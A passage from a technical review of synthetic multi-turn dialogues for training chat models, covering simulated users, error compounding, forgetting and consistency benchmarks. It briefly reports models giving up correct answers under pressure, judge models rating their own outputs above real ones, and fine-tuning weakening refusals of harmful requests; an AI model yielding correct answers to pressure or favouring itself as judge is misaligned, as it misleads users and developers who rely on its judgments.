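because the user hasn't typed the rest yet. SFT trains the student under the second condition too, since the loss for each reply depends only on the text before it. The student therefore learns a kind of average over replies that suited many different continuations. It might learn that visitors who ask about tours often go on to compare them, and so mention two, which is useful. But in the training data the reply always suits the next question, and with a real visitor it sometimes won't. The student gets little practice in recovering when that happens.

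The fixed list also prevents the assistant from getting answers to its questions. If it asked how many people were coming, the visitor's next message would be the prewritten question about the tour. The prompt for the replies therefore includes repeated instructions to avoid unnecessary follow-up questions and to phrase clarifications as suggestions or explanations. This keeps the dialogues coherent, but it gives the student few examples of questions like the one the museum's clerk should have asked about the size of the group.

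### TurnWiseData: related questions in a stack

Graf and colleagues start from a real request, which they call the seed, taken from WildChat conversations in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. GPT-4.1 writes additional user messages based on the seed, each independently of the others. In some conversations these are paraphrases of the seed, to imitate a dissatisfied user trying again. In others they are related questions, to imitate a user exploring a subject. A program combines the messages into a conversation with two to eight user turns, placing the seed last. GPT-4.1 or Qwen 3 32B writes the replies.

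For example, if the seed is a question about what to see in Lisbon in two days, the earlier messages might be questions about which neighbourhoods are pleasant to walk in and when the city is least crowded. Since every message comes from the same seed, the conversation can't drift further from the subject with each turn, as it can in self-talk. The recipe also avoids the expense of running a simulated user. Because the seed comes last, developers can reuse material already paired with it, such as a better and a worse reply for preference tuning.

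GPT-4.1 writes the user's messages without seeing the assistant's replies, which is a weakness because the user can't ask for more about "the second one" or point out a mistake. Even the dissatisfied user only rephrases the request without saying what was wrong. An assistant could often answer the final question well while ignoring everything before it, so these conversations may teach a student model to cope with a long history more than to use it.

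In supervised fine-tuning, stacked conversations alone nevertheless did slightly better on Graf and colleagues' own test than a mixture of stacked conversations and self-talk. Like the stacked conversations, that test consists of related, self-contained questions with the original request at the end, so it favours training data of the same form.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

In most of these recipes, a chat model writes the user's messages, and it tends to write them the way an assistant would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users who brought the same 165 customer-service problems, about airline bookings and online orders, to the same AI agent. The study identified behaviours using word lists and text patterns, so its figures are approximate.

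| Share of user messages that | People | GPT-4o as user |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, where a person might just say that they need help with a return. When something went wrong, simulated users were more likely than people to politely try another approach and less likely to complain. The agent solved 63.6% of the problems when the users were people, and did better with most of the general-purpose models as users, solving up to 77.8%. The people in this study were playing assigned roles, and real customers with their own money at stake might be even less patient.

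This is hard to correct with instructions. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about people and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's behaviours became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models also aren't reliably better at simulating users.

Clear and patient users rarely cause misunderstandings, so the dialogues seldom show how to resolve one. A real visitor to the museum might type "sat 12 cheaper?" The assistant takes 12 to mean noon and says that prices are the same all day. The visitor replies "no, 12 people", and the assistant apologises and explains the group discount. A simulated visitor would more likely write that she is planning a Saturday visit for twelve people and ask about group rates, and the assistant would answer correctly the first time. Similarly, in Kamoi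 and colleagues' simulated meetings, GPT-4.1 produced no misunderstandings when merely prompted.

Generated speech is too tidy as well. Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, compared transcripts of real speech with conversations GPT-4 wrote between children of different ages and the people around them. Fragments, which include hesitations, corrections and unfinished sentences, made up 31–46% of the real utterances. They made up less than 5% of the generated ones, except in conversations with two-year-olds. On average, generated utterances were also closer in meaning to the ones before them (a similarity of 0.38–0.49, compared with 0.22–0.30 in real speech). People type in fuller sentences than they speak, so the gap is probably smaller for chat messages.

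A judge model may rate unrealistic dialogues highly. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026) compared real technical-support chats with chats in which models played both the customer and the assistant. A classifier trained to tell the two apart identified GPT-4o-mini's chats with 100% accuracy, and sixteen volunteers found them the least realistic of the five sources they compared. Yet GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, gave its own customers 4.98 for coherence and the real customers 4.52. A developer who kept the dialogues with the highest coherence scores would therefore tend to discard those that most resembled real customers.

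Unrealistic simulated users may still be adequate for comparing assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) argues that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people in such tests. If a simulated user is too easy for two assistants, the better assistant may still score higher, but a student model trained on that user's conversations doesn't see the difficult cases.

### Simulators trained on real messages

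A more direct approach is to train a model to write what real users write. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise the user's goal in each of about 384,000 WildChat conversations, leaving out the details. They used most of these conversations to train UserLM-8B to predict each user message from the goal and the conversation so far. They started from a base model, which worked better than a chat model, presumably because a chat model has already learned the assistant's habits.

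UserLM-8B's opening messages were about as varied in vocabulary as those of real users, and considerably more varied than GPT-4o's. When UserLM-8B played the user in conversations about coding and math problems, the GPT-4o assistant scored 57.4%, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user. A lower score alone doesn't show that the simulated user is more realistic, because a simulator that garbled the problem would also lower the score.

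In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8B was less similar to people than GPT-4o, with overall scores of 62.0 and 71.2. Its messages contained nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details as people's did, and it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. This result and the earlier one may both be right, because UserLM-8B learned from open-ended chats with loosely described goals, while the customer-service tasks required it to play an assigned customer and convey exact details. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the specialised simulators, which are mostly small, had trouble following such complex instructions.

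The best evidence that real user messages help comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, which trained the same assistant with different simulated users, using the same scoring and training method. In a test with 283 people on writing tasks, participants preferred the assistant trained with a simulator based on WildChat messages to the original assistant in 58.1% of comparisons. When an ordinary chat model played the user in training, the figure was 50.6%, which is no better than chance.

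More elaborate prompts for the role-playing user closed part of the gap with the simulator trained on real messages. On a separate test that used real requests and judge models, the assistant trained with a plain role-playing user beat the original assistant 55.4% of the time. Starting from real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and giving the user personas, such as an impatient one, raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the simulator won 68.4% of the time. Using a larger model brought a significant improvement only for the simulator.

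This experiment used reinforcement learning, so the simulated user reacted to replies from the model being trained. In SFT on finished dialogues, the model never affects what the user says, so the user's realism could matter less.

### Users who are difficult on purpose

Developers can also add specific kinds of difficulty. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, started with a cooperative simulated user and modified it in four ways:

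- **Impossible requests.** A model adds three wishes to the user's goal that the agent has no means of fulfilling, such as a window seat when the booking system doesn't offer a choice of seats.
- **Tangents.** The user brings up personal interests and complains if the agent ignores them.
- **Impatience.** Each failure or delay makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the user stays hostile.
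- **Incomplete messages.** A model shortens messages to imitate terse ones from real chats, or a program cuts them off partway through.

A separate component tracks which facts the user has conveyed. If a message breaks off before giving the number of passengers, the user has to supply it later. The researchers also reran any conversation in which the user left out an essential fact. The agent therefore always gets the information it needs, so its failures come from how it handles the user.

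All the agents Shim and colleagues tested did worse with at least some of these users. When they trained small models only on cooperative conversations, the models improved much less with uncooperative users than with cooperative ones. Training on agreeable users risks creating this gap, though these agents were made for tasks like booking and changing orders, and the gap may be smaller in ordinary conversation. The four behaviours also don't cover everything real users do, such as honestly misremembering a closing time.

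### The case for clean dialogues

Real conversations contain faults that a student model should not copy. Before building ConsistentChat, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of one such fault, inconsistency. They selected three sets of about 10,000 conversations each from ShareGPT, one with high consistency, one chosen at random and one with low consistency, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each. The resulting models scored 6.70, 6.55 and 5.33 out of 10 for consistency, respectively. Two judges from different model families both scored the low-consistency model far below the other two. Choosing the most consistent conversations was only slightly better than choosing at random. The low-consistency set may also have been worse in other ways, such as containing poorer answers.

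It isn't always clear whether staying on topic makes a synthetic conversation better. Chen and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the user's questions within a conversation were. On one of their three measures, ConsistentChat scored 0.923, compared with 0.857 for ShareGPT and 0.813 for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which both contain real users' messages. The researchers present the higher score as a sign of quality. But real users change the subject, and Bunzeck and Padovani treat excess similarity between neighbouring utterances as a sign that generated conversation is unnatural.

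The arguments for clean data mostly concern the assistant's replies, while those for realistic data mostly concern the user's messages. The user's messages don't count towards the loss in SFT, so a user who is vague, changes the subject or contradicts herself doesn't teach the student to do the same, provided that the assistant responds well. A developer could therefore combine untidy user messages with careful replies.

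Misunderstandings are awkward to include because a dialogue that shows the assistant correcting a mistake must also contain the mistake. If the training covers every assistant reply, the student learns to misread "12" as noon as well as to apologise for it. The developer can avoid this by excluding the mistaken reply from the loss, as with the user's messages, and training only on the correction.

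## What the model learns from the dialogues, and what it loses

Few synthetic dialogues contain a mistake for the assistant to correct, so a student model trained on them with SFT gets almost no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. It can be very good at writing the next reply in an error-free dialogue and still handle its own conversations badly.

In the museum's training dialogues, for example, the clerk might always ask how many people are coming before quoting a price. Suppose the student forgets to ask and quotes €8 each. Two messages later, the visitor mentions that there are twelve of them. The student should withdraw the quote and explain the group discount, but no clerk in the training data had to do that. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a maths tutor. When the tutor makes one small error,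 the pupil objects or gets confused. The conversation then no longer resembles the expert sessions in the training data, and the tutor tends to make further errors.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a student's histories move away from its teacher's. The two students had learned to fix software bugs by imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The distance in meaning between their histories and Claude's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Some of that distance may be harmless, because a student can fix a bug differently from Claude without making a mistake.

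### Errors over ten turns

Suppose the student has a 95% chance of getting each reply right, whatever happened before, and nobody corrects its mistakes. The chance that a conversation contains no mistakes is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after ten turns, and falls below half at turn 14. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* makes the same assumptions to estimate how long a task a model can complete.

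Now suppose instead that a mistake in the history raises the chance of another to 30%, a figure invented for this example. The chance that reply number t is wrong becomes:

0.05 × 0.95ᵗ⁻¹ + 0.30 × (1 − 0.95ᵗ⁻¹)

The first part covers conversations that have had no mistakes so far, and the second covers the rest.

| Turn | No mistake up to and including this turn | Reply is wrong, if earlier mistakes have no effect | Reply is wrong, if earlier mistakes raise the rate |
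|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 60% | 5% | 14% |

Over ten turns, the student makes 0.5 mistakes on average if earlier mistakes have no effect and 1.0 if they make later ones more likely. Over twenty turns, the averages are 1.0 and 2.8, so doubling the conversation's length nearly triples the mistakes in the second case. A test that supplies a correct history would show the same mistake rate in both cases, 5% per turn.

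Wang and colleagues derive a general limit on this effect. If H is the number of turns, R the highest possible score per turn and εᵢ the average difference between the student's and the teacher's reply probabilities after i earlier turns, measured on the teacher's histories, then their total scores differ by at most:

R × [H·ε₀ + (H − 1)·ε₁ + … + 1·ε_H₋₁]

In a dialogue of H turns, a deviation in the first reply counts H times because it can affect every turn, while one in the last reply counts once. If every deviation equals ε, the weighted sum is 55ε for ten turns and 210ε for twenty. This is a worst case, and a model that recovers from its mistakes will do much better.

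Some models recover from errors earlier in a conversation more often than others. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave seven open models difficult multiple-choice questions after showing them wrong answers from the user or from their own earlier turns. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers, although some would have matched by chance. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real chat in which a user received code for one method of plotting data, then asked for another method instead. The model carried over a setting from the old code that broke the new code. With its earlier reply removed, the model wrote correct code.

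A larger model doesn't necessarily solve this. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, even models with more than 200 billion parameters did worse after wrong answers. Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed accurate, so for them the invented 30% would be close to the original 5%, at least on simple sums.

### Training on the student's own histories

Developers can reduce the mismatch by letting the student write part of the history. Lauffer and colleagues had the student start on a bug and Claude take over at a random point within the first 30 turns, then trained the student only on Claude's part. Before this training, their 32-billion-parameter student fixed 31.2% of the bugs in a standard test. Training on 3,000 complete Claude attempts raised this to 36.0%, while training on 961 handovers plus 961 complete attempts raised it to 39.0%.

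The rate reached 40.0% with more complete attempts added, but only 31.8% when the training also covered the student's part of each handover. This supports excluding mistaken replies from the loss, though excluding them made no difference for a smaller student with 7 billion parameters. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) also reports gains on software tasks from a similar method, in which student and teacher share the turns and the teacher supplies the training replies.

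Wang and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with reinforcement learning. In maths tutoring, it scored 85.0% when trained on fixed conversation histories and 89.3% when trained on live conversations with a simulated user, though the second figure varied by several points between runs. In document editing, switching to live conversations lowered the score from 33.8 to 26.1. Training the simulated user as well raised the tutoring score to 91.5% and the editing score to 34.6. The researchers describe this as making the simulated user more human, but it was trained on conversations in which a larger Qwen model played the user.

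### What SFT copies

SFT trains the student only on good replies. Suppose a training reply states the clerk's total as "€48", and treat each possible answer as one token. The student gives "€48" a probability of 0.55, the equally good "48 euros" 0.30 and the wrong answer "€120" 0.05. It computes these probabilities from a raw score for each token. One step of SFT lowers the score of every token except "€48" in proportion to its current probability, so it lowers the score of "48 euros" six times as much as that of "€120".

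If other examples say "48 euros", that wording will become likely again, but the wrong price won't. However, a single generator tends to phrase things the same way each time. The loss doesn't distinguish the generator's arithmetic from its phrasing habits, so the student learns both.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested this by telling a teacher model to reason in Spanish. They trained students to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on either the teacher's replies or the student's own, and measured the difference with either forward or reverse KL. Forward KL, which is closer to SFT, penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. In three of the four combinations, the students switched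 to Spanish almost completely. Students trained on their own replies with reverse KL mostly kept to English, probably because the teacher still gave English a high probability after a reply had begun in English.

Generated text is also less varied than human text. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, took about 15,000 questions with human answers and had language models answer them too. The models' answers were about three times as long and shared more wording with one another. Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on different sets of answers and measured how predictable its new replies were to the original Llama. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The original model's own replies averaged 1.30. The average was 1.26 after training on answers from Llama alone, 1.38 after training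 on answers from four small models, and 2.68 after training on human answers. Training on several models' answers therefore preserved a little more variety than training on Llama's alone, but far less than training on human answers.

### TurnWise: 10,000 added conversations

Graf and colleagues tested what synthetic conversations add to a model that can already chat. They started with the version of Olmo 3 7B that had been through SFT but not preference tuning, and continued SFT on 10,000 conversations made with TurnWiseData, their recipe based on related questions. In other runs, they mixed these conversations with self-talk.

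GPT-4.1 judged the replies in three comparisons. The first column of the table below compares the model's reply at the end of a conversation with its own reply to the same request without the conversation, so a score of 50 means parity. The second compares the model's reply at the end of a conversation with an older GPT-4's reply to the request alone. In the third, both models answer the request alone. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

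| Training | Conversation vs own single reply | Conversation vs GPT-4 | Single request vs GPT-4 | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, original | 30.1 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| + 10,000 TurnWiseData | 42.9 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| + 10,000 mixed | 41.9 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| + 20,000 mixed | 42.7 | 22.2 | 24.8 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
| Preference tuning, original | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
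| + 10,000 TurnWiseData | 41.2 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| + 10,000 mixed | 40.9 | 38.7 | 44.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| + 20,000 mixed | 44.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

SFT on the new conversations raised the model's win rate against its own single replies, written without a conversation, from 30.1% to 42.9%. The judge still preferred the single replies more often than not. Instruction following fell from 81.3 to 76.7 and MMLU from 66.7 to 61.4. Random guessing scores 25 on MMLU, so the model lost about an eighth of its advantage over chance. Each evaluation is a single run, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little.

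Training on single exchanges produced most of the gain against the model's own replies. When Graf and colleagues cut the mixed conversations down to their first exchange and trained on those, the win rate rose from 30.1 to 40.2, compared with 41.9 for the full conversations. Against GPT-4, the length of the training conversations mattered more. The score rose from 10.0 to 16.9 with single exchanges and to 20.7 with two, but longer conversations brought no clear further gain. The losses on IFEval and MMLU were about as large with single exchanges, so the multi-turn format did not cause them.

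GPT-4.1 helped write the training data and also judged the results, so it might have favoured a student that had picked up its style. But a general preference for that style should also have raised the student's score on single requests, which used the same judge and GPT-4 opponent. That score rose only from 23.9 to 25.1, while the score in conversations rose from 10.0 to 24.1. Such a preference is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain in conversations. It could still explain part of it if the student used GPT-4.1's style mainly in later turns, where most of its new training replies appeared.

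Reply length could also have affected the comparison of the model with itself, which was not adjusted for length. Judge models often rate longer replies higher, and training may have lengthened the replies at the end of conversations more than the others. But the comparisons with GPT-4 were adjusted for length and also showed a gain.

The test provides little evidence of how the student handles its own mistakes, because another model wrote the earlier replies. When Graf and colleagues replaced these with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores changed by only a point or two. But the final request never depended on the earlier replies, so the student could answer well without using them. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of later user messages in real chats can be answered without the history. The TurnWise results are a less reliable guide to how the student would handle the rest.

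### Preference tuning on similar data

Unlike SFT, preference tuning includes a worse reply to each prompt, which could show a particular fault, such as the clerk guessing the size of the group instead of asking. Graf and colleagues used a stronger model for the better reply and a weaker one for the worse, without marking particular faults. They paired GPT-4.1 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a large Qwen 3 model with a very small one. Because the two replies come from different models, they also differ in style.

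With 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations, preference tuning raised the win rate against the model's own single replies by 6.2 points, about half the gain from SFT. The gain was smaller because preference tuning started from a higher score, having reached 35.0 without any multi-turn data. The final scores were close, at 41.2 for preference tuning and 42.9 for SFT. Preference tuning on 20,000 mixed conversations scored 44.2, the highest of all. IFEval scores changed by about a point in either direction, and MMLU scores barely changed.

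Graf and colleagues recommend preference tuning, or SFT with a strong generator, to avoid losing other abilities. They suspect that SFT depends more on the absolute quality of the replies than preference tuning does. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. For preference tuning, they added the new conversations to Olmo's full set of preference data, where 10,000 new conversations made up less than 5% of the total. For SFT, they seem to have continued training on the new conversations alone. The rest of the preference data may have helped preserve the model's other abilities, and mixing older examples into the SFT data might have done the same.

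### Does the model's own text cause less forgetting?

A model can lose earlier abilities during training, which researchers call forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Schaffelder and Gatt found this with both human and synthetic data, and the harmful answers tended to be of higher quality after training on synthetic data.

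One proposed remedy is to train the model on replies it wrote itself. The original Llama-3.1-8B had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers from other small models and 7.04 on human answers. Because the model already assigns high probability to its own answers, SFT on them should change it less.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) compared three ways of teaching small chat models a new task: SFT on correct replies from the original model, SFT on correct replies from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, and reinforcement learning. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on other tasks, on average. Negative numbers are improvements.

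| Model and new task | SFT on own replies | SFT on Llama 70B's replies | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

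Training on the models' own replies caused less forgetting in three of the six cases and more in the other three. In these runs, the original model wrote all the replies before training began. When the current model wrote new replies before each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. The researchers conclude that the text has to come from the current model, as it does in reinforcement learning.

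Forgetting affected ordinary chat as well. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on single chat requests fell from 41.6% to 23.5% after SFT on Llama 70B's replies to instruction-following tasks, and to zero after SFT on arithmetic. After reinforcement learning on the same tasks, it was 42–43%.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes the model's probabilities on the new task so little. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between the size of that change and forgetting, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

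Piskorz and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they compared training the student on its own replies with training it on the teacher's, keeping the rest of the training the same. They found that the main cause of forgetting was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. At the lower of two rates, average scores on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether the replies came from the student or the teacher. Learning from its own replies did improve the student's performance on harder versions of an arithmetic task by 10–15%.

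The two studies may be compatible. Chen and colleagues trained their smallest models at twice the higher of those two learning rates. When they cut the rate tenfold, the models forgot less but learned the new task less well. The students in the other study learned well at that low rate, perhaps because they had the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A synthetic dialogue normally gives only the token the generator chose. Graf and colleagues kept Olmo's usual training settings, so their results don't show whether a lower rate would have preserved its MMLU score.

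A student can also forget a lot while learning from its own replies if it has a poor teacher. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen base models on mathematics. Qwen3-8B lost 2.8 points on seven other tests after SFT on fixed solutions. A fresh copy trained on its own replies, with the SFT-trained model rating each token, lost 4.1 points. With a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, a fresh copy gained 0.8. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B lost 4.5 points after SFT, but only 2.7 when it learned from its own replies with the SFT-trained teacher.

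Lauffer and colleagues found that their larger student model got much worse at fixing bugs after training only on its own successful attempts. Some of those attempts had succeeded despite long stretches of repeated actions, but the training still did harm after the researchers filtered out the worst cases.

A model's own text can also supplement the new training data. In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), the original model writes text without a prompt, and the developer mixes this with the new training examples. This preserved earlier abilities better than several common alternatives, including averaging the models from before and after training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that such text can replace the original pre-training data for this purpose without loss, and that it allows a high learning rate without much forgetting. A developer could therefore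 add the student's own text to the generator's dialogues, although neither paper tested this on synthetic conversations.

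## Effects on consistency

Researchers have fine-tuned chat models on synthetic dialogues to reduce three faults: drifting off the subject, dropping an assigned role, and giving up a correct answer under pressure. The training reduced each fault in at least some tests, but the gains are often smaller than the headline figures suggest, and in one role the fine-tuned model did worse than before. Very few studies have measured the effect on self-contradiction, such as quoting a price of €8 and later €10.

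### Keeping to the topic

For the main test of ConsistentChat, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on its dialogues, for which Qwen had written the user questions in advance. They also fine-tuned fresh copies of each model on about 15,000 conversations from each of four other collections. Real users wrote the user messages in ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M, while language models wrote both sides of the conversations in ChatAlpaca and UltraChat.

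The tests used two existing sets of dialogues. In LIGHT, people play characters in a fantasy world, such as a royal chef. In TOPDIAL, an assistant has to steer the conversation towards a target, such as a particular song. The fine-tuned model wrote the next reply, and two judge models rated from 1 to 10 how well the reply fitted the flow and main topic of the conversation. The table gives the average rating over both sets and both judges.

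| Training data | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.36 | 4.87 | 3.42 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.09 | 5.48 | 5.50 |
| ChatAlpaca | 6.66 | 6.64 | 5.81 |
| UltraChat | 7.01 | 6.67 | 6.19 |
| ShareGPT | 7.10 | 6.52 | 6.34 |
| ConsistentChat | 7.32 | 6.93 | 6.65 |

Fine-tuning on ConsistentChat gave all three models their highest scores and raised Qwen's from 6.36 to 7.32. But most of the improvement in the table seems to come from learning to chat at all. Qwen started as a base model, and fine-tuning it on just ShareGPT, an ordinary collection of chats, raised its score to 7.10. ShareGPT produced 77% of ConsistentChat's gain for Qwen, 80% for Llama and 90% for Mistral.

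Qwen's results on other tests support the same conclusion. Training on ConsistentChat raised its score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9 to 77.4, although the dialogues cover topics such as home repairs and ticket bookings. The base model probably had much of this ability already and learned to answer in the expected form.

Qwen's developer also publishes its own chat version of the same model, which scored 7.63 in a separate table, higher than the version trained on ConsistentChat. Someone who wants a consistent chat model of this size would therefore do better to download the existing one. The experiment fine-tuned only base models, so it doesn't show whether ConsistentChat would improve the developer's chat version further.

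Scores from separate tables are only roughly comparable. The same judge gave the larger Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct 7.92 on LIGHT in one table and 8.16 in the other. That difference is about as large as ConsistentChat's lead of 0.22 over ShareGPT for Qwen. The lead is still probably real, because ConsistentChat beat ShareGPT in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, test and judge.

The abstract reports a 20–30% improvement in consistency but doesn't specify the baseline. Compared with the base models before fine-tuning, scores rose by 15% for Qwen, 42% for Llama and 94% for Mistral. Compared with fine-tuning on ShareGPT, the gains were 3%, 6% and 5%. In the table, all three models show a gain of 20–30% only when compared with fine-tuning on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the dataset that produced the lowest scores for each model. Qwen fine-tuned on that dataset scored nearly 0.3 points below its base model.

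A second benchmark, MT-Eval, poses the same tasks both over several turns and in a single message, which gives an idea of how much of ConsistentChat's advantage is specific to conversation. ConsistentChat's average lead over ShareGPT was 0.35 points in conversation and 0.28 in single messages, so most of the advantage was present even when the model had no earlier turns to be consistent with. The judge was the Qwen model that had generated ConsistentChat's user questions, which may also have biased the scores in ConsistentChat's favour.

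LIGHT and TOPDIAL also supply the earlier replies, so their scores don't show how consistent the students would be in conversations of their own.

One of the paper's examples also casts doubt on how closely the judges read. A merchant tells his wife to take the children out while he finishes off a cat, and she asks him to come along. The model trained on UltraChat replied that it saw no cats and suggested a picnic, which scored 6. The model trained on ConsistentChat had the merchant stick to the task at hand, add that "the cats can wait" and promise the family some time later. This reply scored 9 and was praised for staying on the subject of the cat, even though it contradicts itself, since the task at hand was to finish off the cat.

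### The effect of inconsistent training data

When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three selections of ShareGPT conversations, avoiding inconsistent conversations mattered far more than choosing the most consistent ones. The model trained on the most consistent selection scored only 0.15 points higher than the one trained on a random selection, and that difference came largely from one judge's scores on TOPDIAL, which were 6.67 and 6.26. The other three combinations of test and judge separated the two models by 0.07 or less.

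MT-Eval's results suggest that the low-consistency conversations also contained poorer answers. The model trained on them scored 6.60 on single messages, where there is no earlier turn to contradict, compared with 7.61 for the model trained on the random selection and 8.04 for the one trained on the high-consistency selection. If inconsistency had been the conversations' only defect, the single-message score should have suffered much less. The experiment supports discarding such conversations, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from inconsistency and how much from poor answers.

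It also allows a rough comparison between selecting real conversations and generating new ones. The same Llama model scored 6.93 after training on ConsistentChat and 6.70 after training on the most consistent part of ShareGPT. ConsistentChat had about 50% more conversations, but that probably mattered little, because the model scored 6.55 with 10,000 random ShareGPT conversations and 6.52 with 15,000.

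### Keeping to a role

LIGHT gives every character a description, but the judges in the ConsistentChat tests saw only the character's name and the setting. They could therefore notice if a chef talked like a chatbot, but not if he contradicted the life story in his description.

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how well models adhere to such descriptions. The models simulated people rather than assistants, playing a partner for open-ended chat, a student with a preferred way of learning and a patient in therapy. Patients are known to be hard to simulate, because chat models playing someone with depression tend to become cheerful after a few messages.

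The researchers used three measures of consistency. Let P be the character's description, r₁ to r_T the character's lines, and J a judge's verdict, which is 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they conflict. The first two measures are:

prompt-to-line = (1/T) · Σₜ J(P, rₜ), for t from 1 to T

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) · Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), for t from 2 to T and every i below t

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the character's description. Line-to-line consistency is the share that fit everything the character has said before, so a line that conflicts with even one earlier line fails. For the third measure, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the character, such as how a patient feels in crowds. The model answers them in character as the conversation goes on, and the score is the share of answers that match the description.

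A character can contradict its description while staying consistent with its own earlier lines. One description has Ethan growing up in Wisconsin and working on sustainability for a brewery. Llama-3.1-8B had him grow up in the Pacific Northwest and work in search and rescue, then kept to that story. Across the open-ended chats, Llama scored 0.99 for line-to-line consistency, which measures agreement between a character's lines, and 0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency, which measures agreement with the description. Line-to-line scores tended to rise in longer conversations, which the researchers attribute to wrong lines agreeing with one another.

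Characters also lost their roles by copying their partners. Deborah, who lives in West Virginia, was talking to a character from Duluth, Minnesota. After a few exchanges, both were repeating nearly the same sentence about the beauty of Duluth's parks.

The judge, Llama-3.1-70B, agreed with human raters on 75–90% of prompt-to-line verdicts, depending on the role, and on 90–94% of line-to-line verdicts. Agreement on the multiple-choice measure ranged from 50%, about chance level, to 78%.

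Abdulhai and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 39,000 lines of dialogue that it and two other small models, Gemma and Mistral, had written. They trained the resulting SFT model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each line in new conversations that the judge found consistent with the description. The table shows prompt-to-line consistency in new conversations.

| Role | Original chat model | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
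|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

SFT produced almost all of the improvement for the chat partner. The paper reports a 58.5% gain from reinforcement learning in this role, but it measured that gain against the original model, so the figure includes the effect of SFT. SFT made no difference on average for the student and made the model less consistent as the patient. Each figure comes from 40 conversations whose scores varied widely, so the drop for the patient is less certain than the large gain for the chat partner.

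The training dialogues explain part of this pattern. As chat partners, Gemma and Mistral had been much more consistent than Llama, with scores of 0.87 and 0.96, so Llama could improve by copying them. As students, they had been less consistent than Llama, at 0.51 and 0.73. As patients, they had been no less consistent than Llama, at 0.67 and 0.86, but copying them still didn't help.

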